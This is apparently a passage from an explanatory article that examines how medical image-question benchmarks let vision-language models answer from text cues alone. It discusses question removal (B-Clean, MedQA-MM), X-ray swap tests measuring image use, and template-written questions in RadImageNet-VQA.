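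### Removing questions that models answer without images

Asadi and colleagues propose a more drastic fix, called B-Clean. The builder first runs every model under comparison on the benchmark without images, removes each question that at least one model answers correctly, and then tests all the models with images on the remaining questions. With three models, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

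| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

It is tempting to conclude that three quarters of the questions contain shortcuts, but B-Clean would also remove many questions from a benchmark that has none. If *n* models guess independently among *k* options, the share of questions that at least one of them gets right is

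1 − (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Three random guessers would remove 48.8% of five-option questions and 87.5% of yes-or-no questions. Ten would remove 89.3% of five-option questions and 99.9% of yes-or-no questions.

B-Clean removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA, well above the 48.8% expected from random guessing, so some of the removed questions do allow shortcuts. But luck must account for many of the other removals. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions correctly without images. If it knew some of the answers and guessed the others at random, it knew about 158 and guessed about 177 correctly.

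The overlap between models supports the same conclusion. If the three models' successes on MicroVQA had been unrelated, about 219 questions would have survived, and 240 did. The models therefore succeeded on largely different questions, which is consistent with lucky guessing, though they might also have used different cues. On MedXpertQA-MM, about 354 questions would have survived if the successes had been unrelated, but 514 did. Shared cues, or memorization of the same questions, probably played a larger role there.

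The surviving questions are a biased sample because every model answered them incorrectly from the text alone. A model that ignored the images and repeated its text-only answers would score 0% on them, not the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA is below chance, but it could mean that GPT-5.1 used the image to correct its text-only answer on about 15% of the surviving questions.

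When a benchmark removes questions that models can answer without the image, questions with wrong reference answers are more likely to remain. If a model reasons well from the patient's history, its answer won't match the wrong reference answer, so the question is kept.

Asadi and colleagues note that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The changes were in second and third place, where the models were only 1.1 and 2.0 points apart after cleaning. With about 500 questions or fewer, gaps that small could easily be due to chance. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with scores from models that took no part in the cleaning.

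### MedQA-MM's hard subset

Wang and colleagues combined filtering with repairs to build MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions chosen from 4,432 candidates. Text-only accuracy is 5.21% and options-only accuracy is 12.33%. A model should score at least 20% even by guessing, because without useful information it has no way to avoid the right answers, so these low scores don't prove that the shortcuts are gone. A score of 5% requires either many refusals or questions chosen because models got them wrong. The second explanation is likely, because the selection process included scores for difficulty and dependence on the image. A model that wasn't used in the selection might do considerably better from the text alone.

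Selection could also explain the strange result that models scored slightly lower with the whole item (26.59%) than with only the image and the options (28.47%). We would expect this if the filter favoured questions whose text points to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 300 errors, and in 32 of them it judged that the question had overridden decisive evidence in the image.

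Faulty items also seem to remain in the set. Medical experts sorted another 70 errors by main cause and attributed 29 to the item or its data, more than to any other cause, and only 15 to misread images. The sample is small, and Wang and colleagues don't extend the proportions to the whole set, but a low score on MedQA-MM clearly reflects more than hallucination. They reasonably call the set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts.

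Builders can reduce the role of luck by running each text-only test several times, with the options in a different order each time. If they removed a five-option question only when a model got it right in at least four of five runs, they would lose about 2% of the questions to three random guessers instead of 48.8%. They should then report text-only scores for models that had no part in the filtering. Repetition doesn't help much with yes-or-no questions, because a model that always says yes is right on the same questions every time. For these questions, it is better to keep the question and change the image.

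### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open systems this way on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. The systems were five VLMs, two language models that received only the question, and one image classifier that received only the X-ray.

The swaps apply to 1,852 questions about whether a finding is present. Suppose a model correctly says that an X-ray shows a pneumothorax. In a same-label swap, it gets the same question with another patient's X-ray that also shows a pneumothorax, so its answer should stay the same. In an opposite-label swap, the new X-ray shows no pneumothorax, so its answer should change. Among the questions that the model first answered correctly, let *U* be the share of answers that stay the same under the same-label swap, and *F* the share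 that change under the opposite-label swap. The measure of image use is

*F* − (1 − *U*).

A model that changes 20% of its answers under the first swap and 50% under the second scores 50 − 20 = 30 points. A model that ignores the image never changes its answer and scores 0. A model that changes 20% of its answers whatever the new image shows also scores 0, so instability doesn't count as image use.

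| System | Accuracy, original images | Kept, same label (*U*) | Changed, opposite label (*F*) | Image use, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
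| MedGemma-27B (text only) | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The accuracy column covers all 2,548 questions, except for RAD-DINO, which can answer only the 1,852 about findings.

LLaVA-Med received every X-ray and answered yes every time. Mistral's answers changed at about the same rate whether or not the label changed. The other three VLMs used the image, but they kept roughly half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. The models fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert.

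Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of how well the models use the image. MedGemma-27B outscored two of the VLMs without access to the X-rays. On the 452 questions in which the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma-4-26B, because most of its answers are "yes". But on the questions that require the image, Gemma-4-26B's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than MedGemma-27B's.

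The image-use score equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measured on the swapped X-rays. A perfect score of 100 isn't realistic, because software extracted most of the labels from reports and some are wrong. Two radiologists in the study provide a rough human comparison. They read 200 of the original X-rays, half with the finding and half without, and were right on 86% and 82% of them. If they did equally well on swapped images, they would score about 72 and 64, around twice as high as the best VLM.

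### What swaps reveal that removal can't

A model can behave quite differently without an image than with one, so a text-only test can miss answers that don't depend on the image. Without an image, Gemma-4-26B refused to answer every question about a finding. Its accuracy therefore fell to zero, which a text-only test would count as a perfect result. But when Gemma received an X-ray that called for the opposite answer, it still repeated its original answer on 46% of the questions it had answered correctly.

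Qwen3-VL-32B has the opposite pattern. Swapping the X-rays shows that its answers depend on them to some extent, even though it kept 64% of its correct answers without an image, which suggests little dependence. Many of those answers may have stayed correct because the model answers "no" about 70% of the time when it has no image.

Replacing the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat is no better as a test. When the three VLMs that use the image did not refuse to answer a question about a finding, they always answered "no", so they kept exactly the correct answers that were already "no". Their accuracy on this test therefore depends on how many of the benchmark's questions have the answer "no".

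Swaps have a weakness, because two patients differ in more than one finding. X-rays with a pneumothorax often also show a chest tube, and a model that detects only the tube would pass many swaps. Restricting the swaps to X-rays taken from the same view didn't change the groups, but it doesn't rule out cues like the tube.

Lotfinia and colleagues covered the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The three VLMs then changed 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. Covering a patch of the same size in a far corner changed only 3.0% to 9.8%, so their answers depend partly on the marked region. The models kept most of their correct answers, but so did two radiologists, who changed 38.4% and 13.3% of theirs under the same test. Some findings are visible outside the marked box, and many boxes are inaccurate. In a sample of 120 boxes, one radiologist accepted 58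 and another accepted 47.

The reader study also shows why benchmarks need healthy cases. On the balanced set of 200, the two radiologists beat every system, and the systems that used the image reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the X-rays that didn't have it. On a second set of 80 X-rays, all of which had the finding, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% by saying yes to everything. A benchmark made up only of such cases would rank a model above the radiologists even if it reported every finding it was asked about, whether or not the finding was there.

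Lotfinia and colleagues tested only open models, but Gu and colleagues ran a small swap test on commercial ones in 2025. For 40 *NEJM* questions, they replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues see the drop as a sign that the models rely on learned pairs of images and answers. But GPT-5 still chose the new answer about half the time, well above chance, so it was using the image. Accuracy could have fallen because the models kept choosing the original answer or because the new images were harder. Counting how often they repeated the original answer would help distinguish these explanations.

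Newer commercial models such as GPT-6.1 Sol have a related problem. They still reported many of the lesions that Gurram had erased. A swap test needs only a model's answers and a label for each image, so anyone who can send the model images can run one.

### Writing questions with fewer text cues

A builder can also write questions with fewer shortcuts in the first place, instead of removing them afterwards. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,000 questions on 1,000 CT and MRI images from a collection that experts had labelled by body part and pathology. The questions come from fixed templates and contain no clinical history. When a question asks which disease is present, the wrong options are diseases of the same body part, so a model can't rule out an option like "meniscal abnormality" just by recognising that the image shows a brain. Every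 such question also has the option "no pathology seen".

Without images, the models that Butsanets and colleagues tested scored close to 25% on the multiple-choice questions, the chance rate with four options. They scored 2% to 10% on the open questions, compared with 11.5% to 33% on VQA-RAD and SLAKE. These lower scores are a clear improvement, and they don't depend on removing questions that particular models got right.

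Butsanets and colleagues go too far, however, when they call the dataset free from linguistic shortcuts. They report text-only results for open and multiple-choice questions but not for yes-or-no questions, where disease frequency remains a strong cue. Of the 1,000 images, 71.9% are abnormal, so a model that calls every image abnormal would score 71.9% on the questions about whether an abnormality is present. Only one of the 12 models they tested with images did better, at 74.4%. GPT-5 scored 27.5%, close to the 28.1% it would get by calling every image normal. Balanced accuracy would have made both problems obvious, because a model that gives the same answer for every image scores only 50%.

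The yes-or-no questions about specific diseases are better in this respect, because Butsanets and colleagues report the results for present and absent diseases separately. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right on 78.1% of the questions whose answer was yes, but on only 21.4% of those whose answer was no, where each error is a hallucinated finding. The average is 49.8%, no better than random guessing.

When the options meant to be wrong come from the same body part as the answer, some of them may be correct, as in OmniMedVQA, because the collection gives each image only one pathology label. For example, a knee with a torn ligament often has soft-tissue swelling too, but only one of these can be the label. Options from unrelated body parts would avoid this problem but would be easy to eliminate.
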